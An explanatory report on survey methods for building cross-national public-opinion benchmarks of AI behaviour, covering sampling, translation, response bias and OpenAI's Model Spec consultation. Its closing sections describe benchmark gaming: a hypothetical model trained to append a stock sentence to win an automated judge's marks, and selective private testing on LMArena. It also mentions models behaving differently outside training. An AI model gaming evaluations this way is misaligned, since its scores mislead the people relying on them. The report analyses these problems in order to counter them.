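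Most of the villagers missing from online panels are already online, so adverts can reach them. *Recruiting Research Participants* (Neundorf and Ozturk, 2025) recommends adverts on Facebook and Instagram as a cheap and consistent way to recruit across countries, including in the Global South. Organisers can aim them at people in particular districts or speakers of particular languages. But users decide whether to click, and the advertising system may show more adverts to people who click often, so the sample may overrepresent people who spend a lot of time online.

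Other panels recruit more widely than Prolific. *From WEIRD to GREAT?* compares two of them, Toloka and Besample, with platforms centred on the West. Participants from Toloka and Besample more often failed attention checks, questions designed to catch people who aren't reading carefully. Some may have failed because they were answering in a second language, so removing everyone who fails could exclude some of the people organisers were trying to reach.

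#### Phone interviews

The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* used phone interviews in 19 of its 21 countries, including Nigeria, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The polling company GeoPoll surveyed about 1,000 people in each country between November 2024 and January 2025. In some countries it dialled random numbers, which can reach people who aren't on any list, and set quotas for age, gender and education.

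Phone surveys extend reach most in low-income countries, where 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone but only 32% of people use the internet, a difference of 25 points. Worldwide, 84% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, only 8 points more than the share of people who use the internet. Phone surveys still miss many people in low-income countries, where 43% of those aged 10 and over don't have their own phone. People may also refuse calls from strangers, and UNDP's methodology statement doesn't include response rates, so it is unclear how selective the samples are.

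UNDP surveyed people in Germany and the United States over the web because few people there now answer phone surveys. People may give a live interviewer a more favourable answer than they would give a web form, so a difference between Germany and Türkiye, for example, could partly reflect the survey method.

#### Face-to-face interviews

The Collective Intelligence Project estimates that Afrobarometer's ninth round reached 98.5% of the groups large enough to count, where each group is the urban or rural residents of one country. Interviewers can explain a question, read it aloud in a local language and notice when someone hasn't understood.

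The round ran from 2021 to 2023, and ChatGPT was released partway through. Global Dialogues runs more often, about every two months. Even face-to-face samples can miss people, because interviewers may be unable to work safely in conflict areas.

Working time gives a rough idea of the cost. At the $8 an hour that PLURAL's evaluators earned, paying 1,000 people for a half-hour online session would cost $4,000, plus the panel's fees. If a phone interviewer completes 10 interviews a day, 1,000 interviews take 100 working days. If a field interviewer completes four a day, they take 250 days, and transport, lodging and supervision must also be paid for. Doing this in 60 countries would take 15,000 days of fieldwork.

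Adding five questions about AI to a survey that is already going into the field, such as the Gallup World Poll, would cost far less than separate fieldwork. The poll covers more than 140 countries, according to the survey software company Lumivero. If an online panel answered the same questions, the results could also show how far its answers differ from the wider population's.

Simulated respondents can't replace this fieldwork. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), 498 simulated people built from the survey records of a South Korean deliberative poll failed to reproduce either the real panel's starting opinions or its later changes.

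#### Voice interviews and local workers

An automated voice interview plays questions over the phone or in an app, so people don't need to read or type. It can run in any language for which the organisers have recordings. In a simple version, people answer by pressing a key. In a more advanced one, they answer aloud, and the system uses speech recognition and a language model to transcribe the answers and ask follow-up questions.

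Errors then become harder to detect. If the software mishears a farmer's dialect, the wrong words enter the data as the farmer's opinion. Organisers can have native speakers listen to a random sample of recordings in each language and count the errors that change the meaning. They also need to keep follow-up questions neutral, since a conversation with a language model can change people's views.

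Paid local workers, like the Karya workers who write questions for the Collective Intelligence Project's Samiksha benchmark, can find problems that outsiders wouldn't think to ask about. But people who can do digital work aren't a random sample of the country, so a percentage based on their opinions isn't a national result. With training, these workers could interview other people nearby, but organisers would have to give them a random list of households, because otherwise they would tend to choose friends and relatives.

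### Which methods can carry a deliberation

Language need not prevent a deliberation. In the 32-country forum of 2022, Stanford's online platform ran discussions in 19 languages, as *Beyond Polarization* reports.

Data costs are a bigger obstacle. The average mobile broadband subscription uses 3.4 GB a month in low-income countries, compared with 20 GB in high-income ones. A group video call can use about 1 GB an hour, so eight hours of discussion would use more than twice the monthly average in low-income countries. Organisers could pay for the data and lend people devices, or use audio only, but they would still need places with a reliable connection.

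A local meeting does not depend on internet connections. Organisers could recruit people door to door, bring them to a town hall and hold the discussion in their own language, with someone to read the briefing aloud. This resembles the original form of the deliberative poll. It costs more per person, and organisers have to cover participants' travel and lost wages. Local organisations can share the work. According to Participedia, the global citizens' dialogue We, the Internet worked with national partners, including groups in Benin and Madagascar, and also involved partners in setting the agenda.

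Messaging apps are an option in between, because people can contribute when they have time and a signal. *Conversational Agents to Facilitate Deliberation on Harmful Content in WhatsApp Groups* (2024) asked people about a chatbot that would collect a group's opinions anonymously and send back a summary. Participants liked reading other members' opinions but expected the task to take too much effort. They thought members would research their answers at first and later reply briefly or not at all, and a few wanted to type less. Voice messages might reduce the typing, but people would still have to form an opinion.

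A phone or voice interview can include a short briefing, though not a discussion among ten people. An interviewer could read two arguments for a proposal and two against it, then ask for the person's view. Organisers could give the arguments to a random half of the sample and compare the two halves' answers. This would measure the effect of the briefing, which is only one part of a deliberative poll.

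### Checking a translation

When people answer in their own languages, differences between countries' answers can come from the wording. For example, if the running question about an "emotional bond" with a chatbot is translated using a word normally used for romance, respondents may reject the bond because they pictured a love affair.

In a common procedure, two people translate the question separately, then settle the differences with a third person who knows the subject. Someone else may translate the result back into the original language. This back-translation catches outright mistakes, but a clumsy literal translation can easily pass. Interviews with a few local people are better at finding this kind of problem. The interviewer asks them to answer the question, then to explain in their own words what it meant.

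Organisers can also give each language version of the question to a random half of a group of bilingual people. With 400 people in each half, the margin of error for the difference is about 7 points, so if 50% accept the bond in one language and 35% in the other, the gap is unlikely to come from differences in the two halves' underlying opinions. The result may not apply to people who speak only one of the languages, and language can affect how people think about a topic even when the translation is good.

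Translating a question doesn't make it relevant. In *Realizing the Full Potential of Big-Team Behavioral Science*, Weinstein, Ghai and colleagues (2026) criticise international projects in which well-resourced Western laboratories design a study and partners elsewhere only translate it and collect data. They cite Many Labs Africa, where a smaller group of African researchers and partners first designed procedures together and looked for practical obstacles. They also suggest combining a shared core of questions with others developed locally. For an AI leaderboard, the core would allow comparisons between countries, and the local questions could form separate national tests.

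### How response style creates a gap

People also differ in how they use answer scales. Some tend to agree with any statement they hear, perhaps out of politeness. Some prefer the ends of a scale, and others avoid them. If one of these habits is more common in one country than another, the survey will show a difference in opinion that doesn't exist.

Suppose that 40% of people in both country A and country B accept emotional bonds with chatbots and 60% don't. People in A answer according to their opinion, but in B, a quarter of those who disagree with a statement say they agree anyway.

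| Statement | Agreement in A | Agreement in B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional bonds with chatbots are acceptable | 40% | 55% |
| Emotional bonds with chatbots are unacceptable | 60% | 70% |

B appears 15 points more accepting than A on the first statement and 10 points less accepting on the second. A model that predicted 40% acceptance for both countries would be right about both, but a leaderboard based on the first statement would mark it 15 points wrong for B.

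Researchers can detect the habit by showing one version of the statement to a random half of the sample and the opposite version to the other half. Agreement with the two should add up to 100%, but in B it adds up to 125%. The extra 25 points are the share of disagreeing people who say yes anyway. Removing their effect gives the true figure, (0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.40. The correction assumes that everyone has a firm opinion and that people on both sides are equally likely to agree out of politeness. A simpler remedy is to ask people to choose between the two statements.

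Extreme answers cause another problem. Suppose people in two countries hold the same views, but those in one prefer the ends of a five-point scale:

| | Completely unacceptable | Somewhat unacceptable | Neutral | Somewhat acceptable | Completely acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country C | 30% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Country D | 10% | 30% | 20% | 30% | 10% |

Both countries have the same average, but 40% of the people in D would have to change their answer to match C. No model could match both perfectly with one set of answers. Merging the two points on each side of neutral removes the gap, leaving 40% against, 20% neutral and 40% in favour in both countries. But it also removes any real difference in how strongly people feel, so organisers should report results with and without merging.

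### Measurement invariance

Researchers often combine several questions into one score, such as an "attachment to chatbots" scale. Measurement invariance means that the questions relate to the underlying attitude in the same way in every country. A simple model of a person's answer to one question is:

answer = τ + λη + error

Here η is the person's actual attachment, λ is how strongly the answer responds to it, and τ is the question's baseline. Researchers test for invariance in stages, checking first whether the same questions belong together in each country, then whether λ is equal across countries, and finally whether τ is. If λ is equal, they can compare relationships, such as how attachment changes with age. To compare countries' averages, they also need τ to be equal.

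Suppose the average attachment is 3 in two countries and the scale has three questions with λ = 1 and τ = 0. In one country, admitting loneliness is shameful, which lowers τ to −0.6 for the question "I feel lonely without my chatbot". That country's average score over the three questions will be 2.8, although its people are just as attached. A test of invariance can identify the faulty question, and researchers can then drop it or let its τ differ between countries.

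If politeness raises the answers to all three questions by half a point, the test can't distinguish it from stronger attachment. Mixing positive and negative statements helps separate the two. Researchers also usually want at least a few hundred respondents per country for these tests. Global Dialogues averages 18 per country, so its data can't establish whether a scale works the same way in, say, Kenya and Japan.

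### Anchoring vignettes

Anchoring vignettes measure how people use a scale by asking everyone to rate the same fictional cases. Imagine a survey that asks people how dependent they are on chatbots, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). It also asks them to rate Sara, who uses a chatbot once a week for recipes, and Omar, who can't make a decision without one. Here are the answers of a typical person in each of two countries:

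| | Own dependence | Sara | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country E | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Country F | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Both people place themselves between Sara and Omar, even though the person in F seems twice as dependent. Replacing each rating with its position relative to the vignettes removes this gap.

The political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced the vignette method in 2004. When they asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in government, Chinese respondents reported having more than Mexican respondents did. After the researchers used vignettes to correct the answers, the order reversed.

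The correction assumes that people rate themselves and the fictional characters by the same standard, and that everyone understands the characters in the same way. The second assumption fails if Omar's behaviour seems reasonable in one country because the alternative is an expensive lawyer. Vignettes are also less suitable for asking whether an emotional bond is acceptable. If people in two countries rate a fictional bond differently, they may have a real moral disagreement, and the correction would remove what the survey was meant to measure.

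### Opinions people conceal

Under a repressive government, some respondents will give the answer they consider safe. UNDP's phone survey included China, Egypt and Russia, where people may be reluctant to criticise the state to a stranger who has their phone number. A survey about AI can easily raise the same problem, for example by asking whether the government should be able to read people's conversations with chatbots.

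When respondents hide their views, the survey result moves towards the official position. A model can then score higher by repeating the government's view than by predicting what people actually think. Wedgwood and colleagues found that models missed the high trust in institutions that Chinese respondents reported, and they treated the survey as correct. That may be right, but if some respondents hid their distrust, the models' errors were smaller than they seemed.

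A list experiment measures how many people hold a sensitive opinion without revealing who holds it. A random half of the sample sees four harmless statements, and the other half sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "The government should not read people's chatbot conversations." Respondents say only how many of the statements they agree with. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.5, about 40% agree with the sensitive statement. If only 20% agree when asked directly, some people are probably hiding their opinion.

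This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 and each half has 500 people, the estimate of 40% has a margin of error of about 12 points. Asking all 1,000 people directly would reduce the margin to about 3 points. The protection also fails for anyone who agrees with all five statements, because their total reveals their answer. Researchers therefore choose the harmless statements so that few people would agree with all of them or none of them.

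Timothy Frye and colleagues used this method in Russia in 2015 to measure support for Vladimir Putin. They estimated support at about 80%, less than ten points below the figure from direct questions. Fear can therefore distort a result without being the main reason for it, so organisers shouldn't dismiss every favourable answer from an authoritarian country.

In a randomised response survey, each person privately tosses a coin. They say "yes" if it lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails. If 60% say "yes", about 50 percentage points come from people who tossed heads. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 20%. This works over the phone, but people have to understand the procedure and believe that nobody can see the coin.

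A simpler sign of caution is a high rate of "don't know" answers or refusals on questions about the government, but not on other subjects. Afrobarometer asks respondents who they think sent the interviewer, so researchers can check whether people who suspect the government give more favourable answers. Anonymous surveys may reduce the fear. Luminate's *Strengths and Limitations of the RIWI approach* describes a method that samples internet users at random and collects no personally identifiable information. But organisers can't invite anonymous respondents back for a discussion or compare their answers before and after it.

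Concealment is especially hard to handle in a deliberation, where people state their opinions in front of strangers. Those who hear others criticise the government may become more willing to do so in the final survey. The results would then show a change of opinion when people had only become more candid, and subtracting the control group's change wouldn't remove the error, since the controls never heard the discussion. A list experiment before and after the deliberation could detect this in principle, but with 177 participants, the average per country in the 2024 forum, its margin of error would be about 30 percentage points.

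## What developers and governments do with the scores, and the objections

A company that asks 1,000 people about chatbots can truthfully say that it consulted the public, and recruitment records can support that claim. It needs different evidence for claims about a test or a model. Participants can check whether a test measures what they said, but only a comparison of models can show that their answers changed a model's behaviour.

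### What OpenAI did with its 2025 survey

The fullest public record of a developer's response comes from OpenAI's survey of people's preferences among chatbot replies. OpenAI divided the resulting proposals into changes of principle and clarifications, which fixed wording that obscured something the Model Spec already supported. The company said it was less likely to change rules with more authority.

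OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), two summaries of OpenAI's announcement, describe these outcomes:

| What participants wanted | OpenAI's decision | The rule in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer permission for political content | Adopted | Allows persuasive content for a broad audience, on any topic, politician or party |
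| More political content tailored to particular people | Declined | Bars content designed to manipulate the views of specific people or groups |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Bars erotica except in contexts such as science, history and art |

OwnYourAI calls the political wording "one of the adopted changes", so there may have been others. The old wording already allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new wording mostly removes doubt about what counts. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives a persuasive speech for an election candidate as an example. Participants therefore got a clearer statement of what the rule already seemed to permit, but they got neither of the requests that would have lifted a restriction.

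The same document helps explain why OpenAI refused tailored persuasion. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him relevant facts and general arguments for the other side, but no arguments built around his circumstances, because anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. OpenAI also bars campaigns from producing messages for individuals or audience segments, even if a human reviews them first. Participants ranked single replies, so they had little reason to consider the effects of a campaign sending a million of them.

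Survey participants favored allowing erotica, which users and developers had been requesting since OpenAI released the first Model Spec in May 2024. OpenAI was already exploring how to allow it for adults. The company noted that participants had judged erotic replies without considering children's safety or emotional reliance.

In its internal review of the proposals, OpenAI considered safety policy, product changes already under way, and whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent. These are sensible criteria, but OpenAI didn't say in the announcement how much each one counted, and the participants had no part in the review.

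Two other passages in the October 2025 version resemble findings from the survey. One is an instruction to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, as when someone who has lost a job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy a rope. The other shows the model criticising conversion therapy, the attempt to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity, as unscientific. But the document gives no source for either passage, and OpenAI's safety staff could have written both without a survey.

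### What happened to the passages in October 2026

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as a basis for judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company also adjusted some defaults and retired much of its detailed style guidance. The rules on political content and erotica limit what a model may produce, so the removal of style guidance does not suggest that OpenAI dropped them.

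Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The red lines, OpenAI's most basic commitments, had not changed. One of them forbids using the models to manipulate people or erode civic participation, so a ban on tailored political persuasion would still be consistent with it. It is unconfirmed whether the clarified sentence was kept word for word or whether the rule on erotica changed.

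Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the new balance, but doesn't mention the earlier survey. Participants could see what happened to their input if a change log linked each passage to its origin and kept the link when the passage moved.

### From a changed rule to a changed model

Changing the Model Spec doesn't immediately change a model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec usually describes behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present. Training may lag behind the Spec or accidentally teach something inconsistent with it. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. When OpenAI published the 2026 version, it again said its models did not fully follow the Spec.

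To track how closely its models follow the Model Spec, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the document's statements as possible. Newer models comply more often, and OpenAI attributes this mainly to real improvement. A small part of the rise comes from testing older models against rules that OpenAI wrote after training them. Anyone looking for the effect of a public consultation faces the same problem, because a revised rule can lower an old model's score even though the model hasn't changed.

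The cleanest way to isolate the effect of public input is to train two models that differ only in that input. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project did roughly this for *Collective Constitutional AI*. They trained one model on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans and compared it with a model trained on principles that Anthropic had written. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories and performed about as well on language and mathematics.

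Both were research models, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this project. This is an unusually clear link between a consultation and the training of a released model, although it involves only one principle and doesn't show how much Claude's replies changed.

OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) makes a similar but less specific statement that pilot studies with about 1,000 people directly informed some of the changes made to the spec that February.

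### What Meta and governments report

The published material from Meta and Stanford's deliberative forums covers what participants concluded much better than what the companies did afterward. The companies' responses to some of the conclusions would be easy to track. For example, participants in the 2025 forum wanted AI agents to ask about a user's culture, and any of the six companies could report how often its agent did so before the forum and does so now.

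The Collective Intelligence Project says that AI laboratories and the governments of India, Taiwan and Sri Lanka have used its work. Anthropic's publications confirm this for at least one laboratory. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has publicly described working with the Project on "alignment assemblies", public deliberations about AI that began in 2023. This confirms that they consulted the public together, but not that the ministry has chosen or rejected a model because of a score.

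The evidence that governments in India and Sri Lanka have used the scores comes mainly from the Project's own statements. Its named partners on the benchmarks there are Microsoft Research India, Karya and Factum, and none of them is a government body. Their involvement shows that the work took place, but not that a government used the results. A tender that required a minimum score would show that, as would a ministry's statement that it had changed a deployment because of a score.

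### Who chooses the questions

Critics can fairly object that the organisers control the agenda. A sponsor that chooses which subjects people discuss can get a favourable result without falsifying any answers. OpenAI generated its survey prompts from its own Model Spec, so the survey was poorly suited to finding concerns that the document omits. Meta chose the countries for its 2023 forum, which was about products it sells, and helped run it.

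The mix of questions can also affect which model ranks higher. Suppose model P scores 0.80 on privacy and 0.50 on emotional bonds, while model Q scores 0.60 and 0.75. Q has the higher average if the questions are split evenly between the two topics, but P does if two-thirds of them are about privacy.

| Questions in the test | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 30 on privacy, 10 on emotional bonds | 0.73 | 0.64 |
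| 10 on privacy, 30 on emotional bonds | 0.58 | 0.71 |

P leads when privacy makes up more than about 56% of the questions. Neither mix is obviously right, and the survey respondents may have had no say in the choice.

The best reply is that somebody has to choose the questions, and developers are the ones who can act on the answers. A consultation without them may be more independent but change nothing. OpenAI also released the survey data for others to analyse and disclosed that participants had wanted two things it didn't provide, which a company interested only in good publicity might have hidden.

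This reply justifies letting developers take part, but not letting them set the agenda alone. Organisers can reserve a share of the questions for participants to write, as Indian chatbot users did for the Samiksha benchmark. They can also ask participants at the end what the survey should have covered, then add the most common answers to the next wave.

### When a majority opposes a minority's rights

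Suppose 70% of a country's people want chatbots to discourage users from joining a small religious group. A test built from this result would score a model higher for treating the group's members worse. More respondents and better translation would make the measurement more precise, but wouldn't fix this problem.

Defenders of the scores can reply that a score describes opinion and doesn't require anyone to follow it. They can also combine public input with fixed limits. In OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, neither users nor developers can lift the rule against content that demeans people for traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation. Adapting ChatGPT to a country can override only the lowest level of rules, except to comply with the law. Even then, the model must tell the user what type of information it has left out and why.

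Someone still has to decide where the limits are. In one pair of examples, a user wants an advertisement for a roommate, and the model should refuse to write "no white people" but agree to write "no parents". Many people would accept that distinction, but it is a judgement about which groups need protection, and another author could decide differently.

The company that draws the line also has its own interests. The Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm as one of its three goals. When OpenAI turns down a popular request, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is protecting people or itself. OpenAI's stated reason for refusing tailored political persuasion is convincing because the harm would fall on people outside the conversation. International human rights treaties could provide limits that neither a company nor a national majority wrote, although someone would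 still have to interpret their general language.

### Treating a country as one set of values

A national score can let a country's largest group speak for everyone else. If 60% of a country's people want a chatbot to mention faith when comforting someone and 40% don't, a developer that sets a national default will disappoint one group. The problem is worse when the standard doesn't come from a representative survey. The NaVAB benchmark, for example, takes its national values from news outlets.

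One practical reply is that governments need national figures because they regulate and buy technology for whole countries. Organisers can publish the answer distribution and the results for large segments beside those figures. A default also does less harm if people can change it. The Model Spec lets a model set aside many rules because of context, without an explicit instruction, so a user who mentions praying every day could get a different response from one who describes a secular upbringing.

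This works less well for people who rarely use chatbots, because they may not know they can ask for something else. Inferring values from a few remarks can also lead to stereotyping. OpenAI suggests that future work might define several defaults, each reflecting a different value system. Users could choose among these, so the developer wouldn't have to guess their values from their nationality.

### Training to the test

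Once buyers or journalists pay attention to a ranking, developers have a reason to improve their position without improving the model. In the earlier rubric for replies to lonely users, encouraging contact with other people counts for half the score, and the example reply scored 0.69. A developer could train a model to end every reply with "Do reach out to someone you trust". If the judge gave full marks for contact, the score would rise to 0.94, even though users would soon learn to skip that sentence.

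Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of pressure on LMArena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the lead-up to Llama 4's release.

Chance alone makes it worthwhile for a developer to test many versions privately. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. In May 2026, when neighbouring models on LMArena were about one point apart, that could have moved a model up around ten places. If the site discards the private votes and starts counting afresh at release, the gain from luck disappears, but the developer keeps any real advantage from having found the version that voters like most.

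The study also found unequal access to data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the votes and conversations, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. In an experiment, adding data from the site to a model's training raised its win rate on similar prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%.

LMArena disputed parts of the analysis. It argued that pre-release testing helps developers find the versions people prefer, and that it isn't unfair for one company to submit more versions than another. This argument has some merit, since a leaderboard is meant to encourage companies to build models people like. But readers who see one score can't tell whether it came from the only version tested or the best of 27.

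LMArena had already tightened its rules in April 2025, after Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation that differed from the one it released. Singh and colleagues wanted further changes, including a published limit on private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores. HUMAINE, a newer leaderboard, recruits its own voters, which gives the organisers more control over who votes but doesn't prevent a developer from testing variants elsewhere and submitting the best one.

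Another weakness of tests based on public surveys is that developers can often download the correct answers. Training on those answers can be legitimate. If a model learns from old surveys how Kenyans and Peruvians differ, and can then predict their answers to new questions, it has gained the ability that a prediction test is meant to measure. The score is misleading only if the model improves on the published questions but not on new ones.

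### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Organisers can check whether a model has been tuned to the public questions by keeping some similar questions and their answers private and comparing the model's scores on the two sets. If each set has 200 questions and scores typically vary by 0.3 from question to question, a gap of more than about 0.06 is unlikely to be chance. The public can't check the private questions for bias, but organisers can reduce this problem by publishing each private set when they retire it and letting an outside group inspect the current one.

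New survey waves also guard against memorisation, since a model can't have memorised answers that people gave after its training ended. Bang and colleagues used recent polls for this reason. Their best model did far better on a long-running American survey, which it may have memorised, than any model did on the new polls. The surveys asked different questions, so memorisation may explain only part of the difference. Replacing every question would make it impossible to track a model's progress, so a programme also needs some hidden questions that stay the same.

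Organisers can limit their own power over the agenda by publishing a large pool of questions and a selection rule before they test any model. If they draw 100 questions at random from a pool of 1,000, they can't hand-pick questions after seeing the results, for example by dropping the ones on which a sponsor's model did badly. The pool itself could still be biased, so participants and critics need a chance to add to it. Evidence that random selection makes public-opinion leaderboards more trustworthy is still lacking.

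Outside audits have a better record. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in effect an audit, revealed how many private versions companies had tested. Auditors of a public-opinion leaderboard would need the same information, along with the raw answers, the weights, any discarded questions and the terms of any sponsorship. They would also need funding that doesn't depend on the companies ranked near the top.

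In at least one documented case, OpenAI kept a fixed limit, its ban on tailored political persuasion, despite participants' preferences. But such limits bind users and developers more firmly than they bind the company that writes them. Mowshowitz found that the 2026 revision moved the rule on controlling an action's side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. He reports consulting an AI model, whose response was that the change made no practical difference given what users could already do. It would be harder for OpenAI to weaken a limit quietly if it had to announce the change in advance, explain it and get an outside body's agreement.
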